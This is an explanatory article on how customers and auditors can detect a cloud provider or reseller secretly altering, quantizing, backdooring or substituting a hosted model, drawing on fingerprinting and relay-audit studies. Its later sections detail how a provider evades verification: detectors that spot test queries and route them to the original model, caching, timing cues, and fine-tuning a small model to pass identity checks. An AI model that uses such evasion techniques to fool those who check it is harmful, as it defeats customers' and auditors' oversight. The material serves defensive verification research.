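# When a Cloud Provider Alters a Hosted Model: Adversary, Access, Success and the Assumptions Behind Detection

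## What happens when a model is hosted by someone else?

A hosted model is a machine-learning model that one company runs on its own computers and other people use over the internet. The user's software sends an input, such as a photograph or a question, and receives an answer through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which programs exchange requests and replies. Most large language models reach their users this way. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the cost of running such a model, which takes accelerator chips, data and engineers that few organizations have.

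Customers of platforms such as AWS Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Hugging Face and Replicate use hosted models through API calls. *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) notes that the architecture, weights and exact version are hidden from them, so they cannot see whether the model that answers is the one they uploaded or the one they pay for.

### What a model is and what it returns

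A model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it. He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

$$y = f_\theta(x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the parameters. Most of the parameters are weights, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as the numbers that represent the strength of connection between nodes in the network. Training is the search for values of $\theta$ that make the outputs fit known examples. Afterwards the values stay put, and running the function on a new input is inference. The software around the weights is fairly generic. It will run one set or another depending on which file it loads, so altering a model can come down to changing a file of numbers.

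An image classifier takes a picture and picks one class from a fixed list. It computes a score $z_c$ for each class $c$ and uses the softmax function, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, to turn the scores into probabilities that are positive and sum to 1. The API may return all the probabilities, the few most likely labels, or only the top label (label-only access). Suppose a classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.81, and 0.74 after somebody edits the weights. A customer who receives probabilities can see the change, but one who receives only the top label gets "stop sign" both times. In tests by He and colleagues, which used images built to react to changes in the weights, fewer than three images exposed the alterations they tried when the API returned probabilities or several labels. With only the top label, they needed more images, but still fewer than ten.

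A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

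where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, use this distribution to characterize the model that the user pays for. Any one answer is a single draw from it. An honest provider that receives the same prompt twice will often return two different texts, so a customer cannot simply compare an answer with a stored correct one, as the owner of a classifier can. Turning the randomness off helps, but small numerical differences between machines can still tip the choice of a token.

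Some APIs also return log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave a token, so a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69 and 0.01 gives −4.6. A customer learns far more per query from these than from the text. When Cai and colleagues compared eleven providers in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens at each position, Together.ai and Cohere for a single token, and AWS Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic for none. Providers can also withdraw log-probabilities, and several had already removed or restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct full distributions.

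### The parties, and what the customer holds

The provider is the company that runs the model and returns its answers. The customer uploaded the model or pays for access to it. Many customers build products on a hosted model, and the end users of those products may not know which provider runs it. The verifier is the customer or an auditor acting for customers. It checks whether the served model, which produces the answers, matches a reference model, which is a trusted copy or deployment of the model that should be running.

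Real markets also have intermediaries. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) includes a broker who sells access to a model developed by someone else but never sees its weights. Zhou and colleagues add resellers and gateways that relay traffic to an upstream provider. To the customer, such a relay is the provider, because the customer receives replies only from it.

How much a verifier can do depends first on what the customer holds, and that differs between three hosting arrangements.

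- **An uploaded model.** The customer trained the model or commissioned it, sent a copy to the provider and kept the original. It can run any input at home and knows what the output should be.
- **A rented open-weight model.** The developer has published the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets the bar at complete weights and tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and obtain its full probability distribution. The customer holds no copy at the start but can download one, if it has the hardware to run it.
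- **A rented closed model.** The developer offers hosted access only. The customer has no copy and can get none.

A verifier of a closed model can compare one endpoint (an address that accepts queries) only with another. *KBF* (2026) studies a third-party relay that claims to pass queries to a well-known model. An auditor without access to weights or routing logs compares the relay's answers with those of the developer's official endpoint. If the official endpoint is itself in doubt, the auditor can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal that something changed, but not whether the original was the right model.

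Two cases cover most of the published work. In the uploaded case, a firm trains an image classifier for traffic signs, keeps the original and uploads a copy to a cloud provider whose API returns only the top label. In the rented case, a customer pays by the token to use an open-weight language model of 70 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Cai and colleagues use as their example. The customer receives text and, from some providers, log-probabilities. Anyone can download that model, but it takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so few customers can run it comfortably.

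### Ways to change a model

A tamper is an undisclosed change that makes the served model differ from the agreed one. A substitution is a tamper in which the provider serves another model, or a cheaper version of the same one, under the agreed name. A provider may do this to save money, to cause harm, or by accident.

Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, which saves memory and cost and slightly changes the outputs. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists one 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B, at 51.8 gibibytes in 16-bit form and 28.8 in 8-bit form. The 70-billion-parameter model would shrink from about 140 gigabytes to about 70. Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the output. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on additional data, which can change its behavior a little or a lot. A backdoor is a hidden change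 that makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a chosen trigger. He et al. give the example of a face-recognition model that identifies people correctly, except that it labels anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses "A. J. Buckley".

The first three are everyday engineering. A provider that sells an 8-bit version as an 8-bit version has tampered with nothing.

### Why a file hash does not settle the matter

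Cryptographic hash functions have long solved this problem for ordinary files. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, the digest, and in practice changing even one bit of the file produces a different digest. A publisher posts the digest, and anyone who downloads the file can recompute it and compare. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how much of software security relies on hashes. For example, an audit of a device's firmware includes a hash, which identifies the exact binary audited.

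The firm can try the same with its uploaded classifier. It computes the digest of the weight file before uploading, later asks the provider for the digest of the file on the server, and finds that the two match.

The firm has learned very little from the hash, because the provider computed it and the firm received only a string. The check works for a download because the person checking has the file and can hash it. A provider that has altered a hosted classifier can keep the original file and hash that one, or skip the hashing and send back the string it knows the firm expects. Wang and colleagues list publishing a fake hash among a dishonest provider's options. Even a truthful hash doesn't prove that the serving program runs the hashed file unchanged. The original may stay on disk while the program loads a different file, or the program may load the right file and round its weights to 8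 bits in memory.

The rented language model has the same gap and a further one, since its answers depend on more than its weights. Ristea and Mavroudis list other factors, including the system prompt (instructions that precede the user's text), the retrieval pipeline, misuse filters, inference settings, hardware and serving software. The provider can change all of these whenever it chooses. A model's name determines which service receives a request, but not exactly what produces the answer. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model conspicuously agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The name "GPT-4o" stayed the same throughout, so a name can stop identifying one model even when nobody is cheating.

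Labels that the provider attaches are not obviously more reliable. Ristea and Mavroudis examined OpenAI's "system_fingerprint" field, metadata returned with API replies, in 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. They concluded that none of the six names, including dated snapshots, resolved stably enough for the field to serve as a reliable reference. A customer renting a closed model cannot check a hash either, because it has no model file from which to compute one.

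A digest becomes useful again if something other than the provider's word connects it to the running program. Hardware attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program and model it loaded, is meant to provide this connection, but it needs the provider's cooperation. Without attestation, the verifier can only send inputs and study outputs. The inputs it sends to check the model are test queries. The rest of the traffic consists of ordinary queries, the kind customers normally send.

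### What a threat model states

Whether studying the outputs can work depends on what the provider is able and willing to do about it. Security researchers set down such suppositions in a threat model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. A detection scheme also has to say what the attacker cannot do and which parts of the setup everyone trusts. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, do so for an uploaded classifier:

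- The adversary is the provider that hosts the model.
- Its goal is to serve a modified model to ordinary users and still pass the verifier's checks.
- It has white-box access, meaning that it sees the weights and internal values. It also reads every incoming query, chooses every reply and may keep a copy of the original model. The verifier has black-box access: it sees inputs and outputs, and in this case only the top label.
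- Its knowledge varies. In some experiments the provider knows which method the verifier uses to build test queries, and in others it does not.
- It has not seen the particular test queries in advance, and it does not collude with the verifier.
- The verifier and the storage that holds the test queries are trusted.

Research on hosted models seldom describes all this in common terms. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies and found that different fields make incompatible assumptions. Work on jailbreaks assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, work on model theft treats the provider as the victim, and work on cryptographic inference assumes a provider that is curious about the customer's data. Most research centered on the model, they write, assumes the provider is trustworthy. A defense that works under one of these assumptions may give no protection under another.

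Published detection rates for uploaded classifiers depend heavily on assumptions about the provider. He and colleagues report that fewer than ten test queries catch more than 99.95% of the attacks they evaluated, and Wang and colleagues report 100% detection, also with fewer than ten. Both figures are for a provider that runs every query through the altered model. Hoque and colleagues gave the provider a detector trained on test images made by the verifier's own method. The detector recognized 98.1% of images built with PublicCheck and wrongly flagged 1.0% of ordinary images. A provider with that detector can use selective answering, sending flagged images to its saved copy of the original model and the rest to the altered one. Under those conditions, all five methods that Hoque and colleagues tried needed more queries than ordinary images would have.

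Wang and colleagues' threat model already includes a provider that trains a discriminator to spot test queries, and they relied on smooth, natural-looking images to defeat it. But the provider can also inspect what each image does inside the model. Hoque and colleagues' detectors are strong evidence that, for the methods they tested, looking natural to a person is not enough to avoid detection by such a provider.

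The list of trusted parts can matter just as much. *KBF* assumes that the relay may know the test algorithm and the public test queries, and may route each query according to its content, the account, the load or the time. It also assumes that the relay cannot interfere with the official endpoint, the auditor's own computer or the connection between the auditor and the APIs. However well the test performs under these assumptions, they do not cover the case where a customer suspects the official endpoint.

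## Who would tamper with it, and why?

A customer can end up with a changed model in four ways. The provider may change it to cut costs or to make it misbehave. An employee or an intruder may change it on the provider's machines without the provider's knowledge. An honest provider may also change it by accident, through a fault in its serving software.

Research papers often don't separate deliberate changes from accidental ones. Cai and colleagues define substitution to cover a provider acting "intentionally or unintentionally", and their examples include raising profit margins and rerouting requests when the chosen model is overloaded. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which presents an audit for gateways, lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes of the same symptom. Grouping deliberate and accidental changes does no harm in a statistical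 test, which compares outputs regardless of motive. But the distinction matters a great deal in a threat model, because a provider that cheats might try to recognize test queries, whereas one with a bug won't.

### Cutting costs

Storing the rented language model at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks it from about 140 gigabytes to about 35. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store a scaling factor for each block of weights. Each copy of the 16-bit model needs at least two accelerator chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while a 4-bit copy fits on one and leaves about 45 gigabytes free for customers' requests. Using half as many chips saves the provider a lot of money, though it doesn't exactly halve the cost of an answer.

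Shrinking the uploaded traffic-sign classifier would save almost nothing, because an image classifier with 25 million weights takes up only 100 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Anyone who alters it probably has another reason.

A relay owns no chips, so it saves money on the model access it buys. It can send some or all requests to a cheaper model and still charge for the advertised one, as *KBF* describes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's official price for GPT-5 as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price, a query with 500 input and 500 output tokens costs a little over half a cent, and a relay that answers it with a small open model keeps most of that.

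Cheating pays if

$$s \cdot f \cdot N > p \cdot L$$

where $s$ is the saving per altered query, $f$ the share of traffic altered, $N$ the number of queries in some period, $p$ the chance of detection in that period and $L$ the loss that follows detection. The numbers below are invented, apart from the reseller's saving, which follows roughly from the GPT-5 price.

| | Named cloud vendor | Anonymous reseller |
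|---|---|---|
| Saving per altered query | $0.0005 | $0.005 |
| Queries per month | 100 million | 5 million |
| Share altered | 50% | 100% |
| Monthly gain | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Loss if detected | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Monthly chance of detection at which cheating stops paying | 0.05% | 50% |

Both providers gain the same amount from tampering, but the vendor should stop if it expects to be caught once in 2,000 months, while the reseller can continue until it has a 50% chance of being caught.

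The chance of detection also rises with the share of traffic altered, so a provider can reduce its risk by altering less. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a relay that sells GPT-6 Astra but answers part of the traffic with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model. Its test, which compares accuracy on questions chosen to separate the two models, flagged 4.0% of simulated relays when a quarter of traffic was replaced, 77.7% at half and all of them at full replacement. If customers ran that test once a month and left whenever it raised a flag, the relay's operator would lose $25,000 a month on average by replacing everything and slightly more by replacing half, but would still earn about $4,250 by replacing a quarter. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the detection rates are optimistic, because they picked the questions using answers from the same substitutes.

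A provider that swaps in a smaller model to cut costs has to hide the change, because it saves money only while customers believe they are getting the original. It won't spend more on hiding than it earns by cheating. One way to hide is to answer suspicious queries with the original model, which the provider must then keep available. A provider with one copy would have to hold both the 140-gigabyte original and the 35-gigabyte shrunken version, which takes more memory than honest service. A provider with 100 copies could shrink 95 and keep five, and would need about 4,000 gigabytes instead of 14,000. A relay can forward suspicious queries to the official endpoint and pay full price only for those. A check on a rented model must therefore work against a provider that hides, except perhaps when the provider is very small and runs its own chips.

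### Does reputation keep a provider honest?

Some researchers assume instead that the provider will not tamper. Work on private inference aims to let a cloud run a model on data it cannot read. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps prompts and answers inside a protected virtual machine controlled by the customer, while the provider's chips do the heavy arithmetic on masked numbers. The paper assumes the provider is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data passing through. The paper justifies this by arguing that the provider's business depends on customers' trust, which detected tampering would destroy. It leaves a fully malicious cloud out of scope.

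This is reasonable for Huang and colleagues' purpose. A curious provider can read prompts without leaving a trace in the answers, but tampering changes the answers, and somebody may notice. In terms of the sum, they are assuming that $p \cdot L$ is large.

For a named cloud vendor, $L$ is surely large, because the vendor has a legal identity, contracts and other products that the same customers buy. But much of the argument depends on customers detecting the change. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of quantized models from that of the originals, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. If customers see only text and run no better test, their chance of detecting a quiet switch to 8 bits could be below even the vendor's 0.05%. Reputation should therefore deter a vendor far more from crude substitution, such as serving an 8-billion-parameter model as the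 70-billion one, than from a slight one. Deterrence also weakens if customers stop checking because the vendor has so much to lose, since $p$ then falls.

The assumption is weak for anonymous resellers. Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to official models through an undocumented route, often to people in regions where the developer doesn't sell. They found 17 by searching the code that accompanies research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid corporate registration. Four had closed by the time of writing. A seller that can close and reopen under another name has a small $L$, and its customers may have no one to sue. These services had been used in 187 academic papers, so demand doesn't seem to suffer.

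### What tests of resellers have found

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three of the 17 services between September and December 2025. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of queries and finds the known model whose answers are closest. It identified 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) as running a model other than the one sold. On six endpoints of their own, where they knew which model was running, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so 11 mismatches are hard to explain as errors by the tool.

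The identity of the substitutes is much less certain. At two services, the model labeled "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Yet those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems. Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, solved 3.33% of the same problems when Zhang and colleagues ran it directly. A second test, which compares whole distributions of answers, also distinguished both endpoints from the official one. These endpoints probably weren't providing the ordinary GPT-5 service, but it is doubtful that they were running GLM-4-9B.

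An endpoint can also pass the identity check and still give worse answers. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its own fingerprint at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% at the official API to about 37% at each of them. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the real model but cut or switched off its reasoning budget, which would also save money.

Two other studies support this. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers on answers from official APIs and applied them to ten commercial gateways. The GPT-5 classifier recognized 97.09% of answers from the official API and the same share from one gateway, but only 34.91% from another and 13.09% from a third. Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that sell GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and found accuracy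 differences at nine. One low-price relay answered 41% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, against 100% at the official API, and the gap was almost as wide in a second round 11 to 18 days later. Results were less stable across the whole sample, where seven of the 35 retested relay-model pairs gained or lost a flag for an accuracy difference.

Price is a poor guide to which sellers deliver the model they advertise. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten cheap relays and two of ten that charged the official price or more, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07) and the sample was not random. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy across their 24 endpoints. One service charged 9% more than the official rate for GPT-4o-mini but returned answers that matched Qwen2.5-7B.

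None of the three studies proves that anyone meant to cheat. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between the name a model is sold under and its fingerprint, and they state that it does not establish the operator's intent. A reseller may buy from another reseller that deceives it. On the medical questions, the three services agreed with the official Gemini-2.5-flash in 49.57% to 49.65% of cases, a narrow range for separate businesses. A shared supplier would explain this, but performance figures alone cannot establish the cause.

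Instructions that a relay adds to the prompt can also lower scores, even when the model is unchanged. In an early pilot, Wu and colleagues removed an explicit instruction about refusals, and the Opus score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40. They do not name or accuse any relay. Only routing rules, supplier invoices or an admission from inside the business could prove intent.

A bill is easier to check than a model's identity. Lin and colleagues found that eight of the ten gateways charged exactly what they should have, but one charged $11.09 for usage that came to $6.81 at its own published prices. A customer can prove such an overcharge with receipts, without fingerprinting the model, though a software error could have caused it.

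### Wrong answers on purpose

A provider that wants the model to misbehave is after something other than savings on hosting, so the cost-cutting calculation mostly doesn't apply to it. It might want traffic-sign software to misread a stop sign that carries a certain sticker, or a coding assistant to recommend a harmful package. It has good reason to hide, and hiding is easier for it than for the cost-cutter because it needs only a few wrong answers. Research on uploaded classifiers mostly assumes this kind of adversary. The traffic-sign firm needs a check that works against such a provider, since one wrong answer can cause an accident. A customer who rents a language model to summarize meetings might reasonably decide to check only for substitution.

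There is little public evidence of such providers. Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 relay responses to coding and setup requests for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses, and confirmed no cases of injected content. But the test requests were short and harmless, with no real credentials or running tools, and an attacker may wait for requests that have them. Wu and colleagues also cite a study of routers for AI agents that did find malicious edits. A relay that edits text in transit doesn't alter the model, but the customer still receives a bad answer.

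An insider or intruder may want the same things but has to deceive the provider as well as the customer. A file hash is of little use against a dishonest provider, but it lets an honest one discover that someone has replaced a file. An honest provider also has logs, clean copies and an interest in finding out. An intruder who can replace a weight file may not control the software that routes queries, and without that control can't answer selectively. The customer still needs a check that works against this actor, because the provider may not have noticed anything. But the customer can often assume a less powerful opponent, and can take a suspicious result to the provider.

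The change can happen before the file reaches the provider. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers who publish fine-tuned models with hidden triggers on public model hubs. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, cites research in which quantization itself triggers malicious behavior. A provider that downloads a ready-made 4-bit file to save money could therefore unknowingly install a backdoor. Patodiya also cites a scan that found more than 320,000 self-hosted language-model services reachable from the public internet. That exposure could give an intruder a way in, but it does not mean the services were compromised, and none of these sources documents an intruder who changed a commercial provider's model.

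### Faults at an honest provider

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a hosted model going wrong, in which three faults affected its Claude models in August and September 2025 without any attacker being involved.

- **Misrouting.** From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in load balancing on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
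- **Corrupted output.** A misconfiguration on August 25 occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- **A compiler bug.** New code for choosing tokens, also deployed on August 25, exposed an error in the software that translates programs for Google's TPU chips. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether.

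Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot verify this, but the company's account is detailed and unflattering, and it names a compiler error that the compiler's own engineers were helping to fix. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), had already announced on September 12 that the company had found the causes. One would expect this behavior from an honest but slow provider.

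To a customer running tests on August 31, the misrouting would have looked much like a provider secretly answering one request in six with something worse. Routing was "sticky", meaning that a user who had reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so two customers could have run the same test and honestly reported opposite results. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted.

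The slow detection also matters for the reputation argument. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. Its standard evaluations had missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. If a provider with full access needs weeks to find a fault it wants to find, a customer's chance of catching a small deliberate change through everyday use must be low.

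Files can also be faulty even when nobody has damaged them. Patodiya tested 305 model files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Seven of them, all low-bit versions of small models, solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and each matched the published file exactly, so the ordinary quantization procedure had made these models useless. The first version of the study had reported the files as defective conversions, and only the rebuild corrected this.

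An honest provider doesn't try to evade detection, so a check for faults doesn't need to withstand evasion. It does need to run often, from several accounts, and to detect faults even when only a small share of answers are bad. It also has to avoid false accusations, which is difficult. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that a changed configuration can make a test reject a relay that is still serving the right model, and that the effect varies by model.

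## What can the provider see, know and do?

Test queries run on the provider's machines, so a provider that wants to hide a change can study each test before replying. It has several powers that help it hide the change, and a relay that resells someone else's model has most of them too.

| Power | What it defeats | Does a relay have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights and internal values | Test queries that merely look ordinary | Not for a closed model |
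| Seeing every query | Repeated use of the same test queries | Yes |
| Keeping a copy of the original model | Comparison with stored correct answers | It can forward queries to the official endpoint instead |
| Choosing which model answers | Tests that assume one model answers everything | Yes |
| Caching answers | Fixed or published sets of questions | Yes |
| Withholding log-probabilities | Tests that need them | Yes |
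| Seeing account, timing and payment data | Ordinary-looking queries that arrive in an unusual pattern | Yes, for its own customers |

Access to the weights lets the provider screen queries by their effects inside the model. Hoque and colleagues built their detectors mainly on values from a single run of the model, so screening a query takes little more computation than answering it. Access also lets the provider shape its change so that a known check still passes. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a way to verify a language model's computation, describes such a case. Suppose a check covers only the K largest numbers in the vector from which the model computes its next token. An attacker can alter the other numbers, as long as none of them rises into the top K, and the check will still pass even though the text can come out very different.

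A provider that logs its traffic can save a test query with its correct answer and recognize the query next time, so Wang and colleagues use each test image only once per user, within a limited period. Sending all the queries together also helps the provider. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies audits that ask whether a platform's model treats groups of people fairly, and assumes that the platform receives the whole batch before it answers anything. The platform can then plan its answers as a set, and the auditor can't use early answers to choose later questions.

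A provider can cache its processing of a prompt or the answer itself. Caching the prompt is harmless, because the server still draws a new answer each time, but Bruckner (2026) counts replaying a stored answer as a violation. *One Token Is Enough* identifies language models by how often they give each answer to trivial requests, such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Many of the replies in that study came from servers that had cached the prompt. To detect replayed answers, Bruckner looked for endpoints that gave the same answer every time and also replied unusually fast. Of 2,040 groups of repeated requests that produced only one answer, 14 were fast by this measure, but none was fast enough to suggest a replay. A provider that stored many genuine answers, replayed them in random order and added a delay would probably escape this screen.

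Withholding log-probabilities attracts little suspicion, since some providers offer none to anyone. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider offering them can still cheat by taking them from the original model, or from a cache, whenever it suspects a test.

The provider may be able to spot an audit without reading the queries. One of Bruckner's audits takes 240 requests for a single word. If they all arrive within ten minutes from a new account, the provider can guess that the account is being used for an audit. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for networks in which strangers run models for one another, includes an adversary that uses message timing to work out whether a machine is doing normal work or being checked. Hoque and colleagues' detectors ignored timing and account history, so a real provider could do better. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has its auditor pose as a normal user. To do that well,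 the auditor needs normal-looking accounts and payments as well as normal-looking queries.

### Selective answering

Selective answering means that the provider uses the original model for queries it suspects are tests and the altered one for everything else. Suppose the provider has put a backdoor into the traffic-sign classifier, so that it labels a stop sign with a yellow sticker "speed limit 80". The edit also slightly shifted some other answers. The firm has a specially built image that the original classifier labels "yield" and the altered one labels "priority road".

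1. The firm sends the image to the API.
2. The provider runs it through the saved original, gets "yield", and reads the internal values.
3. A detector, which the provider trained on test images it made itself, turns those values into a score. The score is above the threshold.
4. The provider returns "yield".
5. The firm compares this with its stored answer, finds a match and concludes that nobody has touched the classifier.

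A minute later, a car sends a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow sticker. The score is low, so the altered model answers, and the car receives "speed limit 80".

The detector doesn't have to be very accurate, because the provider loses almost nothing from a false alarm. One user gets an honest answer to an ordinary photograph. Missing a test image is more serious, because the firm may then catch the provider. The provider can therefore set the threshold low and accept many false alarms. When Hoque and colleagues' detectors had to cover five methods at once, they flagged 3.3% of ordinary images, a rate the researchers think the provider can easily tolerate.

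In the rented case, running the 70-billion-parameter original on every prompt just to read its internal values would cost the provider more than honest service. The provider needs a less expensive way to spot test prompts, such as comparing the text of each prompt with known test prompts, which Cai and colleagues list among its options. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, tried this with a small neural network trained on past test prompts. Flagged prompts went to a 7-billion-parameter model and the rest to its 1.5-billion-parameter relative. LLMmap, which uses a small set of special prompts, accepted the service as the larger model in 70% of trials with the filter and 4% without it. The filter made no difference against a test that used everyday chat prompts.

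*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* describes evasion of a fairness audit as a platform showing one model to its users and another to the auditor. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with access to only one interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. Because the platform knows the queries and the fairness measure, it can find and return a set of answers that passes. The auditor then knows that the interface complies, but the platform itself may not.

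The traffic-sign firm has an advantage over a fairness auditor. It knows the one correct answer to each test image, so a provider can't pass by making up plausible answers. But a provider with the original model can use it to answer the test images, so the result also applies here. If every image passes, the firm learns only that whatever answered them agrees with the original on those images. To learn more, it needs test images that the provider can't pick out, or access to answers that went to real users.

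### How much does the provider know?

Researchers grade providers on different scales. Bruckner has three tiers:

- An oblivious provider substitutes a model and ignores the traffic.
- A filtering provider recognizes known test prompts, for instance because someone published them, and sends those to the real model.
- An emulating provider tries to reproduce the real model's answers with a different model.

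Hoque and colleagues vary what the provider knows about how the verifier builds its test images:

- The provider knows the method. It runs the method itself and trains a detector on the results.
- The provider knows that the verifier uses one of several methods. It trains a detector for each and flags an image if any of them reacts strongly.
- The provider doesn't know the method. It trains on other methods and hopes that the detectors carry over.

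Bruckner ranks providers by what they do rather than by what they know, as Hoque and colleagues do. All the providers in Hoque and colleagues' settings count as filtering providers in Bruckner's tiers, so a claim that a scheme "resists filtering" needs to include what the filter's designer knew. For example, the detection rate for PublicCheck images was about 98% when the provider knew the method, but fell to 54.4% when the detectors were trained without it.

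Despite that gap, it is poor security practice for a verifier to rely on keeping its method secret. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. Methods are hard to hide because researchers publish them, many customers use the same software and employees change jobs. A leaked method also takes far longer to replace than a leaked key, which can be replaced in seconds. Zhang, Li and Wang add that outsiders can't check or trust an audit whose method is secret. An accused provider would also have no way to contest the result.

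In a check on a hosted model, the particular set of test queries plays the role of a cryptographic key. Zhang, Li and Wang's attacker knows the type of query the auditor uses and the rule that turns answers into a verdict, but not the exact queries. Keeping the queries secret gives no protection, though, if the method that generates them makes them all look alike. Someone who knows how a cipher generates its keys still has to guess the right one, but a provider can run the method to learn what its test images look like and then recognize them without guessing any particular image.

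### Does imitating a model amount to running it?

Bruckner argues that a provider that emulates the claimed model is not a problem, because matching that model's answers on arbitrary prompts is "tantamount to running" it.

He is right about arbitrary prompts, almost by definition. If a provider matched the real model's distribution of answers to every prompt, customers would be getting the product they paid for, even if the provider used different weights.

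A cheap imitation is unlikely to get that far. Zhang, Li and Wang consider one weight matrix $W$ in a large model and its counterpart $W'$ in a small one. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, and $W'$ has the lower rank. The provider adds a correction $AB$ of rank $r$, which is how low-cost fine-tuning usually works. If $r$ is smaller than the difference between the two ranks, then for any choice of $A$ and $B$

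$$\max_{\|x\|=1} \|Wx - (W' + AB)x\| \;\ge\; \sigma > 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of $W - W'$. In other words, some input always exposes an error of at least that size. The proof covers a single matrix and this one kind of fine-tuning. It does not rule out a smaller network that, taken as a whole, computes nearly the same function. For that, Zhang, Li and Wang rely on the general finding that larger models can do more.

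The argument fails when the provider only has to imitate the real model on one recognizable class of prompts. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ measure how much the test queries vary along each direction in the model's internal space. Zhang, Li and Wang show that the best correction of rank $r$ has an average squared error of at most

$$\|W - W'\|^2 \sum_{i > r} \lambda_i .$$

If the queries differ from one another in only $r$ directions, the sum is zero and the small matrix can match the large one on all of them, though it remains as weak as before on other inputs.

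They found the same pattern in whole models. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, to pass as its 7-billion-parameter relative. Before fine-tuning, the LLMmap identity check accepted the small model as the large one in 12% of trials. Afterward it did so in 95%, slightly more often than it accepted the real large model (92%). The small model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, stayed at 38%, against 59% for the large model.

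The trick worked less well against Model Equality Testing, a broader test that compares whole distributions of answers to everyday chat prompts. That test accepted the fine-tuned model in 23.3% of trials and the real one every time. Using everyday prompts isn't enough on its own, though. A small classifier that also judged answers to such prompts accepted a fine-tuned Gemma 2B as Qwen2-7B, a model from another family, 95.2% of the time, while LLMmap never did. Zhang, Li and Wang explain such failures with another theorem: if a test measures only a few features of the output, a correction that takes little compute can match just those features. None of the models they imitated had more than 14 billion parameters, so imitating a 70-billion-parameter model could be harder.

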